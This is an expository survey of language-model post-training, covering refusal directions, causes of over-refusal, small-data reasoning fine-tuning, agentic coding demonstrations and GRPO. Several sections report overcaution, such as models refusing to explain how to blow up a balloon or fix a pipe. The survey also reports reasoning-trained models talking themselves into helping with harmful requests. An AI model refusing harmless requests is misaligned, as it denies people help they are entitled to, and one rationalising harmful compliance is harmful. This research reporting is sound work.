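Measurements inside the models also suggest that a simple mechanism controls refusal. A model represents each token in a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list, and a prompt can match it strongly or weakly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each one, the strength of a single direction largely determined whether the model refused. When the researchers strengthened that direction in Gemma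 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous.

Later work found more than one such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 sets of prompts that models should or do decline, including requests for help with crimes, questions that assume the model has a body, and questions too incomplete to answer. They found a direction for each set and measured how similar the directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

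Strengthening any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The researchers balanced a test set so that Gemma-2-9B initially declined half of the prompts it should decline and half of those it should answer. Each direction raised both rates above 90%. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. One produced remarks about not being human, another short expressions of confusion, and others legal or moral objections. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, along with others specific to a topic or style. They studied only three chat models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may be organised differently.

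Strengthening a model's tendency to refuse therefore increases both correct and mistaken refusals. Training can easily strengthen this tendency, but how precisely the model separates requests it should refuse from those it should answer depends on which features of a request trigger refusal.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Bianchi and colleagues saw the problem in their own models. They asked 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest, a test set built from phrases such as "kill time" and "shoot a photo". The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was needlessly cautious on more than half of them. They suspected that the training data had too few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

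Kim and Kim tested whether the form of the refusals was also to blame. They took 256 of the same safety examples and 1,024 general ones from Alpaca. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rewrote each safety response as a short refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by at least two sentences of reasons. It then produced versions with the statement moved or removed and with the reasons made more or less specific. Kim and Kim fine-tuned copies of four base models on each version. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below.

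| Content of the 256 safety responses | Harmful requests complied with: AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Harmless look-alikes answered: XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons, then refusal statement | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
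| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

All six versions taught the model to withhold help with plainly harmful requests, so testing only those requests would show little difference between them. But the model trained on the usual format, an apology followed by an explanation, answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it replied that it could not explain anything that might cause harm or damage. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions for inflating the balloon. When asked how to blow up a house, this second model gave no instructions and warned that doing so is illegal and dangerous, but never said it was refusing.

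The scores are low partly because the judging was strict. For the harmless requests, Kim and Kim counted a response as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical caution, even if an answer followed. An and colleagues counted such responses as answers. In a very similar set-up, with 1,000 Alpaca responses and 200 refusals, they found that Llama-3.1-8B declined 25% of XSTest's harmless questions, far fewer than the 61% that Kim and Kim report. The difference in definition probably explains much of that gap. The differences between rows of the table are more reliable than the scores themselves, because Kim and Kim used the same judge and standard for every row and got similar verdicts from a second judge, GPT-5.1.

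Removing the refusal statement may make a model slightly less safe. In Mistral-7B, replacing the usual format with reasons that name the requested act raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 49% to 83%, but compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct. Kim and Kim also used four harder sets, which include requests worded to get around safety training. On these sets, the Llama model trained on reasons alone complied with 20% of requests on average, compared with 21% for the one trained on the usual format.

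More examples did not stop the models from refusing harmless questions. When Kim and Kim increased the safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples, the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 48% to 16% with training on bare refusal statements, and from 39% to 35% with statements and reasons. With reasons alone, it barely changed, from 71% to 70%. Training on reasons alone remained the best of the three for every model and every amount of data. More examples could also do little to reduce compliance with harmful requests, because 256 had already brought it down to 5% or less on AdvBench in all four models.

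Using a larger model helped less than improving the training examples. Llama-3.1-70B, trained on the usual format, answered 50% of the XSTest questions, 11 points more than the 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the refusal statement from the smaller model's training data had added 32 points. The smaller model could evidently tell many harmless requests from harmful ones, but the standard examples had trained it to rely on something else.

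### Two rules that fit the same examples

To find out what the models were relying on, Kim and Kim blanked out the words of a request one at a time and measured how much each word affected the model's choice of first token. They inspected the results by hand for harmless XSTest questions that contain risky words. In the model trained on the usual format, the most influential words were the risky ones in 61% of cases and uninformative ones in another 30%. In the model trained on reasons alone, the most influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of 79 cases.

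A further experiment tied the refusals to single words. For each of "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", the researchers trained a model on data in which only responses to requests containing that word began with a refusal statement. This affected about 51 of the 256 safety examples. The model with statements for "shoot" answered 72% of 50 harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone, and its scores for "drug" and "kill" barely changed. The pattern held for all five words, although the models answered fewer of the "money" questions whichever word received the statements.

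The refusal statement can make a model overcautious even if it doesn't refuse anything. Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", followed by the usual reasons, and Llama-3.1-8B answered only 44% of the XSTest questions. Asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model thanked the user, described the dangers of working with pipes and recommended a plumber. The phrase began every safety response in training and presumably almost none of the general ones. A single alarming word in a question could therefore be enough to make the model begin with the phrase and continue with a cautious response. As this explanation would predict, using 15 differently worded refusals instead of one standard statement raised the score from 39% to 55%. The length of the reasons was not the cause, since reasons cut to a single sentence worked as well as longer ones.

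Why extra refusals fail to correct this becomes clearer with two possible rules. One is to refuse when a request contains a risky word, and the other is to refuse when it seeks help with something harmful. If every training request with a risky word is also harmful, the two rules call for the same responses. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the training examples $D$ on the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(\text{word rule} \mid D)}{P(\text{intent rule} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{word rule})}{P(D \mid \text{intent rule})} \times \frac{P(\text{word rule})}{P(\text{intent rule})}$$

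The first fraction on the right compares how well the rules predict the examples. If they predict them equally well, the fraction is 1 whether there are 256 examples or 2,048, and the model's initial odds between the rules don't change. An example on which the rules disagree does change the odds. If the word rule gives a helpful answer to a question about killing weeds a probability of 1% and the intent rule gives it 90%, adding that one example multiplies the odds in favour of the intent rule by 90. Fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate these odds, but it also can't teach a model to prefer one rule over another using examples that both explain equally well.

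A contrast pair supplies the missing information most directly. It consists of two requests that contain the same alarming words but ask for different things, one paired with a refusal and the other with an answer. Adding reasons to refusals can help even without new requests. A standard apology fits all 256 harmful requests equally well, so a model can predict it without using the content of any of them. To predict that counterfeiting money is illegal, it has to connect the explanation with the act in the request. This would explain why reasons that named the act worked better than reasons about "such behaviour".

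The reasons seem to help most when they are part of the training data. Kim and Kim took the model trained on the usual format and prompted it to reason before answering, which raised its XSTest score only from 39% to 41%. Two existing methods that adjust a model as it generates, without further training, raised the score to 50% and 52%. With the same methods, the model trained on reasons that named the requested act scored 86% and 84%.

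### Training on look-alikes and reasons together

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful, in 44 categories. One language model wrote each request and tried to make it look dangerous, while another judged whether it really was. The researchers then gave the request to several other models and kept it only if at least one refused and a final check found it harmless. In effect, this process searches for requests that a model would refuse if it refused whatever looks harmful, but would answer if it refused only what is harmful. A fixed group of models refused an average of 40% of these requests, compared with 12% of XSTest's.

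Each answer in the training set distinguishes the safe and unsafe meanings of the request, responds to the safe one in detail, explains what would make the unsafe one a concern, and ends with a caution. A second version adds a long passage of reasoning before each answer, for training models that write out their reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues first tested 29 existing models. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the 1,100 test requests. Larger models generally did no better. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters fully answered 78% of the requests, while one with 405 billion parameters fully answered 56%. This suggests that whether a model answers depends more on how developers train refusal than on how much the model can understand.

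They then fine-tuned several base models on 12,000 demonstrations, with and without 1,300 examples from their own dataset. The demonstrations came from either Tulu 3, a general mixture, or OpenThoughts, a collection of written-out reasoning. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. OR-Bench is another set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Training data | Harmful requests handled safely: AdvBench | SORRY-Bench | Harmless requests handled helpfully: OR-Bench | FalseReject |
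|---|---|---|---|---|
| General demonstrations | 100% | 95% | 45% | 57% |
| The same, plus 1,300 look-alikes | 100% | 96% | 65% | 99% |
| Reasoning demonstrations | 17% | 33% | 98% | 97% |
| The same, plus 1,300 look-alikes with reasoning | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The general demonstrations had already made the model refuse, and the look-alikes reduced its false refusals without making it less safe. Its scores for mathematics and general knowledge did not fall either. The gain was 41 points on requests from the same source as the training data but 20 on OR-Bench, so part of the larger gain probably comes from training on requests in the same style.

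The reasoning demonstrations, by contrast, left the model willing to help with almost anything, harmful or not. Adding 1,300 careful answers, all to harmless requests, then made it handle every request in AdvBench safely. The model may have learned to examine what a request might be for.

Learning to hedge every answer would also produce high scores. Zhang and colleagues use a measure that counts a partial answer as safe when the request is harmful and as helpful when it is harmless. Most of their training answers are partial in this way, with useful information surrounded by warnings. A model that answered every request like this could score close to 100% in all four columns without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Many such answers would count as refusals under the standard that Kim and Kim applied to harmless requests.

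The training changed the models' token probabilities beyond the opening of a response. Zhang and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' comparison with three of their models and 1,000 responses that refused requests from their dataset. The models trained on look-alikes still differed from their base models well past the first five tokens, and by more than the developers' own chat versions did. One would expect training on reasons to have this deeper effect, since a model can't produce reasons by choosing an opening and continuing in the usual way, but the effect isn't evidence that the reasoning is good.

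Comparison with a released chat model gives some idea of how far a few hundred well-chosen examples can go. In Kim and Kim's tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned with its full recipe, answered 85% of the harmless XSTest questions and complied with 7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The same base model, fine-tuned on 1,024 general examples and 256 examples with reasons naming the requested act, scored 80% and 4%. Few examples were needed, but a 70-billion-parameter chat model had rewritten each response to give a specific reason. FalseReject's 1,300 examples took even more work, because several models wrote, attacked and checked each request before another wrote the answer.

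## Teaching reasoning and coding by demonstration

Refusing a request mainly requires a model to begin its response in the right way, while solving a hard competition problem may require it to write thousands of tokens without a fatal mistake, or to notice and repair its mistakes. Developers use SFT for both, but they usually need far more demonstrations for mathematics and code. In early 2025, however, two groups reported large gains in competition mathematics, one from 1,000 worked solutions and the other from 817. These results are the best-known counterexamples to the idea that capabilities need a lot of data, and later experiments have tested how much a model can improve with so few examples.

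### Learning from fixed solutions

In a reasoning demonstration, the response is a chain of reasoning followed by an answer, and the SFT loss normally covers both. People write few of these demonstrations. Developers usually generate them with a stronger model (distillation) and discard solutions that fail a check. For much of Olmo 3's programming data, Ettinger and colleagues generated up to 16 solutions per problem with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and filtered them using test cases written by GPT-4.1. Such a dataset therefore requires a lot of automatic marking before SFT begins, although the student model trains only on the solutions that passed.

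During training, the student predicts each token of a demonstrated solution from the tokens before it, but in use it has to build on its own tokens, including any wrong ones. Yu and colleagues list this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the main weaknesses of plain SFT for reasoning, along with overfitting and limited generalisation.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long solution. If a solution has $n$ steps, and the model gets step $i$ right with probability $s_i$ regardless of the other steps, its chance of getting them all right is

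$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves a 20-step problem 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, but training has to remove four-fifths of the single-step errors to get there. On a 100-step problem, the 99% model's success rate falls to 37%. Scores on hard problems rise slowly partly because the model has to become more reliable at things it already gets right most of the time, and tokens it already expects have little influence on SFT.

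The formula leaves out recovery from errors. A model that gets 95% of steps right, and notices and fixes 80% of the wrong ones, has an effective accuracy of 99% per step ($0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8$). Demonstrations that include checking and backtracking can teach this habit, but polished textbook solutions contain no examples of it.

*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the formula with real attempts at a geometry problem split into four subquestions. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions answered the first two correctly in all eight attempts, the third in seven and the fourth in three. Multiplying these rates predicts a 33% success rate for the whole problem, and the model solved it in three of eight attempts, or 37.5%. Eight attempts are too few for a precise test, but one difficult step caused most of the failures, so the uniform 95% in the example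 above is a simplification. On another problem, a similar model failed one subquestion in all eight attempts but still solved the whole problem once, so solving a problem does not strictly depend on answering each subquestion separately.

### Large gains from a thousand solutions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini model write its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and then any question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring long solutions, until they had 1,000 questions across 50 subjects. They took 384 of the 1,000 from sources they trusted enough not to filter further.

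Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. It raised the model's score on the main test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), from 26.7% to 50.0%. AIME is a contest of 30 problems for strong high-school students. The score reached 56.7% with a technique called budget forcing, in which a program stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait". The last 6.7 points therefore came from extra computation at test time.

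In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems selected from tens of millions. They kept only problems that strong reasoning models often failed, and gathered solutions from people and several models. They studied the correct solutions together to decide what made one good, then used rules and a language model to choose among them. The model's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%.

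Both groups also trained the same starting model on other data.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Muennighoff and colleagues* | | | |
| None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| Random choice from the pool | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| Spread evenly over subjects | 1,000 | 26.7% | 91.2% |
| Final selection (s1) | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| The whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
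| *Ye and colleagues* | | | |
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| NuminaMath, shorter solutions | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| OpenThoughts, long solutions | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| Final selection (LIMO) | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

Training on the whole s1 pool took 394 processor-hours, compared with 7 for the selected 1,000 examples, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. But the test had only 30 problems, too few to show that the other 58,000 examples were useless. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points in favour of the selection to 20 points in favour of the whole pool. On MATH500, which is easier and has 500 problems, a model trained on 1,000 random examples scored within three points of one trained on the final selection.

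Scores for the same model also vary with the testing method. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16. When Sun and colleagues averaged eight attempts, the starting model scored 14.6%, LIMO 53.8% and s1 35.8%. LIMO's gain from 817 examples was still large in this retest, but s1's gain was smaller than first reported. Sun and colleagues suggest that single runs may have inflated some published results.

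The small counts also leave out much of the earlier supervision. Alibaba had already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to follow instructions before the two groups trained it on their own examples. The group that used 1,000 examples had first generated 59,000 solutions, and the group that used 817 had first searched through tens of millions of problems.

### What made the small sets work

Both groups credit pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model was already exposed to a great deal of reasoning in its trillions of tokens of pretraining text, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge. In their view, a task's difficulty does not by itself set a minimum.

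Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretrained knowledge by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. This model has the same size and architecture as LIMO, but its pretraining data included less high-quality mathematical and programming text. It scored 10.0% on AIME, 47 percentage points below LIMO. Alibaba had also fine-tuned the two starting models differently before this experiment, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

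*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a similar comparison with a much larger training set, using several models fine-tuned on the same 939,344 examples. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 scored 31.5% with 8 billion parameters and 53.7% with 70 billion. Qwen 2.5 Math, which has only 7 billion parameters but had extra pretraining on mathematics, scored 56.4%, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary Qwen 2.5 of the same size. The extra pretraining therefore added seven points even after fine-tuning on almost a million demonstrations.

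The way the solutions were written also mattered. Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced the Gemini solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes at length and often checks its work. In Sun and colleagues' retest, the model trained on these solutions, s1.1, scored 56.3%, about 20 points more than the original, which was trained on the same 1,000 questions. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels by how clearly they explained and verified each step. Training on the best level gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

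Correct answers seem to matter less than one would expect. A grading model marked only 53.6% of the solutions in the original s1 set as correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones to capture the reasoning process. Yu and colleagues similarly report that reasoning paraphrased by a language model can be better training data than reasoning constructed by hand, even when the paraphrase contains errors.

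In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that models learn a way of working. They fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions, then varied the data. One version kept only the short summary at the end of each solution. Another replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, with LiveCodeBench as the programming test.

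| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Mathematics, summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning and summaries | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| Programming, long reasoning | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% |

Training on another model's long attempts at a number game improved the model's performance on competition problems more than training on 20,000 summaries of competition solutions. Long solutions to programming problems raised its AIME mathematics score nearly as much as long solutions to mathematics problems did. The subject still matters, since the programming data gave a LiveCodeBench score 12 points higher than the mathematics data. Both this study and *LIMO* found that training on NuminaMath's solutions made a model worse, which suggests that the cause was the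 quality of the solutions rather than chance in one training run.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found the same contrast outside mathematics and code. Training on short mathematical solutions raised Mistral-7B's score on school word problems from 40.7% to 72.4% but slightly lowered its scores on most general reasoning tests. LIMO improved on its starting model by about a tenth on both graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and its answers in those subjects also became much longer.

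Stronger models improve more from training on the same solutions. Training on Countdown reasoning raised the AIME score by 27 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 14 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. It made almost no difference for InternLM2.5-20B, which solved fewer than 2% of the problems before training. Ren and colleagues found that weak models tended to copy the length of the demonstrations without learning the useful habits of checking and backtracking.

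*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strong claim that results like s1's reveal a reasoning ability "latent in pretrained weights". The evidence from repeated sampling is more mixed. Given eight attempts at each AIME problem, the starting model solved a third of the problems at least once, and s1.1 solved about 78%. Fine-tuning therefore let the model solve many more problems within eight attempts. The starting model might have solved them too in a few thousand attempts, so whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught a new one again depends on how many attempts are allowed.

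### Where a thousand solutions stop being enough

Sun and colleagues divided the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME by difficulty, because an average score can hide large differences between problems. They called 4 problems easy because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved them more than half the time, and 10 medium because models fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples did. On another 4, which they called extremely hard, every model but one in their main comparison scored below about 10%. They called the remaining 12 hard. They then fine-tuned the Qwen model on increasing numbers of correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and included two public models, OpenThinker and OpenThinker2, that others had trained from the same Qwen model.

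| Solutions | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 78.1% | 58.8% | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| 500 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 91.3% | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 63.8% |
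| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 100% | 95.0% | 47.9% | 64.2% |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100% | 97.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% |

Training on 100 examples made the model worse, presumably because it had begun to imitate long reasoning without being able to complete it. Between 500 and 1,000 examples were enough for the medium problems, whichever branch of mathematics the examples came from, as long as the solutions were long and in DeepSeek-R1's style. This result is partly due to how the medium group was defined, since it consists of problems that similar small-data models had already solved. However, the new training runs used different examples, and a repeat with the 2025 AIME gave the same pattern.

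On the hard problems, accuracy kept rising well past 1,000 examples. Sun and colleagues describe a roughly logarithmic rise that levels off near 65%. A plateau near 50% fits the figures at least as well, because accuracy did not clearly change between 5,000 and 114,000 examples, and a model that DeepSeek distilled from 800,000 examples also scored 50.0%. Among the fine-tuned models, only OpenThinker2 scored higher, and its data differed in more than quantity. There were only 12 hard problems, so the level of any ceiling is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 78.1%, so the models trained on its outputs had not acquired all of its ability.

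The students mostly lacked reliability. One model, trained on 1,000 geometry solutions, solved 90% of all the problems at least once in 32 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% in eight. On a typical attempt, the student solved 59% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 79%. Because errors compound across steps, we would expect this pattern from a model that knows the necessary steps but sometimes gets one wrong.

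Sun and colleagues found that selecting examples carefully helped less than adding more of them. For each hard problem, they trained on the 90 most similar problems in their pool, which a developer could not do for an unseen test. This raised the model's score on the hard problems from 28% to about 33%, while doubling the number of ordinary examples raised it to 38.5%. In *s1*, by contrast, training on selected examples scored 13 points higher than training on a random thousand. The two findings can be reconciled because Sun and colleagues' ordinary examples were already long, correct solutions from a strong model, whereas the random thousand in *s1* included easy questions and short solutions. Further selection seems to add little once a set has passed those basic filters.

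None of the fine-tuned models made progress on the extremely hard problems, whatever the amount of data. One problem asks for the chance that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where red ones were. Counting the cases by number of blue corners works well, but DeepSeek-R1 keeps trying a more complicated counting method that it uses on many such problems. The student models, fine-tuned on its solutions, pick up such habits. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the students' solutions to medium problems with DeepSeek-R1's, it rated about half as almost identical in approach and the rest as mostly similar, even for students trained on different branches of mathematics.

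Olmo 3's scores fell after further SFT on a stronger model's responses, which may reflect a limit of this kind. Ettinger and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the model had little left to gain from imitation.

### How often the model sees each solution

The number of examples needed also depends on how many passes training makes over them. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over about 2,500 solutions with one pass over about 20,000, keeping the number of training steps and the number of examples per step the same. The smaller set gave an AIME score of 61.7% and the larger one 48.0%. Eight passes over all 20,000, with more examples in each step, raised the score only to 66.0%. An experiment that makes a single pass can therefore overstate how many examples a model needs to learn reasoning.

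Short training can also hide gains in other skills. After one pass over the mathematical data, the model had improved in mathematics, but its scores for following instructions and for chat had fallen. With further passes, these scores recovered and rose above their starting levels. Early in training, the model's answers became much longer and followed unproductive lines of reasoning, but they shortened as accuracy improved.

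Studies disagree about how long a demonstration should be. Yu and colleagues report that longer reasoning usually helps, and that one group found length more important than the difficulty of the problems. Another group found that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that the best length is greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models.

### Demonstrations of software work

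Fixing a bug in a real program involves reading files, running commands and responding to their output, so a demonstration has to record a whole session of work. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline for producing such sessions in bulk. It turns changes that programmers made to public code into tasks, each with the project as it stood before the change and a hidden set of tests. It keeps a task only if the unchanged project fails the tests and the programmer's change passes them. This leaves between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks from about 236,000 changes. Another model then attempts the tasks, and its sessions become demonstrations.

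A result from August 2026 suggests that some of what such sessions teach has little to do with code. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets, planning schedules and searching for documents. None of the tasks involved software, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

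The 363 tasks were only part of the supervision. The model first learned from 3,000 successful sessions by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, because without them it rarely completed enough of a task for reinforcement learning to work. Successful sessions typically run 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the demonstrations alone would total roughly 270 million tokens. The model then trained on the 363 tasks with reinforcement learning, making eight attempts at each prompt, and each attempt was scored by the share of requirements it met. The study doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

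The changes in the model's work look more like better habits than new knowledge of programming. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and reread less. The average attempt added 112 lines of code, down from 416. This report classes running tests as a behaviour because the model could already do it, but changing that behaviour raised a score that measures capability. The evidence comes from a single training run by researchers at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They did not compare training on office tasks with training on an equal amount of software work.

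### What published recipes contain

Developers of general-purpose models use far larger datasets than these experiments did. The table gives the number of examples in the SFT data for Tulu 3 and for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. The Laguna figures are derived from the token shares that Poolside reports. Laguna's mid-training has its own row because it already consists of chat, reasoning and coding demonstrations.

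| Recipe | Mathematics | Code | General chat | Safety | Total, with other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 334,252 | 142,275 | 116,872 | 110,983 | 939,344 examples |
| Olmo 3 | 857,545 | 669,352 | 82,856 | 86,224 | 2,253,916 examples |
| Laguna, mid-training | 24 billion (all reasoning) | 18 billion | 18 billion | No separate category | 60 billion tokens |
| Laguna, each SFT pass | 1.2 billion | 30 billion | 8.8 billion (all non-agentic) | No separate category | 40 billion tokens |

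Other recipes use a similar number of examples or more. DeepSeek used 800,000 to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and the developers of Ouro, a family of small reasoning models, used 8.3 million.

Much of this bulk comes from the number of skills involved. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 examples of one other kind at a time. Nearly every addition improved results on some test, so they kept a portion of each. For instance, adding examples with precise instructions raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7% to 70.4% but hardly changed the mathematics score. Repeated problems, such as those in Olmo 3's mathematics data, also add to the totals.

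The extra mathematics data in these recipes improves scores moderately. When the Tulu 3 developers removed all 334,252 mathematics examples from the 8-billion-parameter model's training data, its score fell from 76.2% to 64.1% on school word problems and from 31.5% to 23.5% on competition problems. The model could evidently do much of the mathematics without them. Still, Olmo 3 scored 73.5% on the 2024 AIME after SFT alone, well above s1 and LIMO, although it began from a different base model.

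The safety counts are the most surprising, because 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough in experiments by Bianchi and colleagues. Tulu 3 has more than a hundred times that many, and Olmo 3 has nearly as many as Tulu 3. Part of the difference comes from the larger size of these datasets. Safety makes up 3.8% of Olmo 3's examples, close to the 3% that Bianchi and colleagues recommended, but 11.8% of Tulu 3's.

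The Tulu 3 developers attribute the rest to the range of situations they wanted to cover. They wanted the model to reject unsafe requests reliably and to handle requests that are incomplete, that it cannot carry out, or that treat it as a person. Their data includes direct requests and attempts to trick the model, in both harmful and harmless versions. They also report that contrasting examples helped prevent false refusals, which adding plain refusals would not do.

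Leaving out all the safety data lowered the model's average on six safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same. The data is therefore useful and does little harm elsewhere. But the comparison was only between all 110,000 examples and none, so it's unclear whether a model needs that many.

Training on long reasoning creates a further need for safety data. Ren and colleagues found that it weakened their models' resistance to harmful requests much more than training on the summaries alone. The models reasoned their way to helping, for example by concluding that a request was "for educational purposes". Ettinger and colleagues reused Tulu 3's safety prompts for Olmo 3 but had DeepSeek-R1 write new responses, so that each demonstration includes the reasoning before the reply.

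## Training on whether the final answer is right

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need written solutions, but it takes a lot of computing time, because the model has to make many attempts and may learn nothing from a large share of them. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

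### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each training step, the current model writes a group of attempts, often eight, at each problem in a batch. It chooses tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the recorded one and 0 if it doesn't.

The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write this quantity, the advantage, as

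$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

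Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in an attempt with a negative one. A limit keeps any one batch from changing the model too much. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the quantity that training makes large, for each token, as

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

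The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip function keeps that ratio within $\delta$ of 1. With $\delta$ at 0.2, a common setting, training stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%. The model then writes new attempts and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

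*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) writes the reward as zero at every token except the last. Every token in an attempt still has the same advantage, so training makes the sound steps in a failed attempt less probable along with the mistake. Sound steps become more probable overall because they appear more often in successful attempts, but it takes many attempts for this pattern to outweigh chance variation. This is one reason some developers score individual steps instead.

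### Groups that teach nothing

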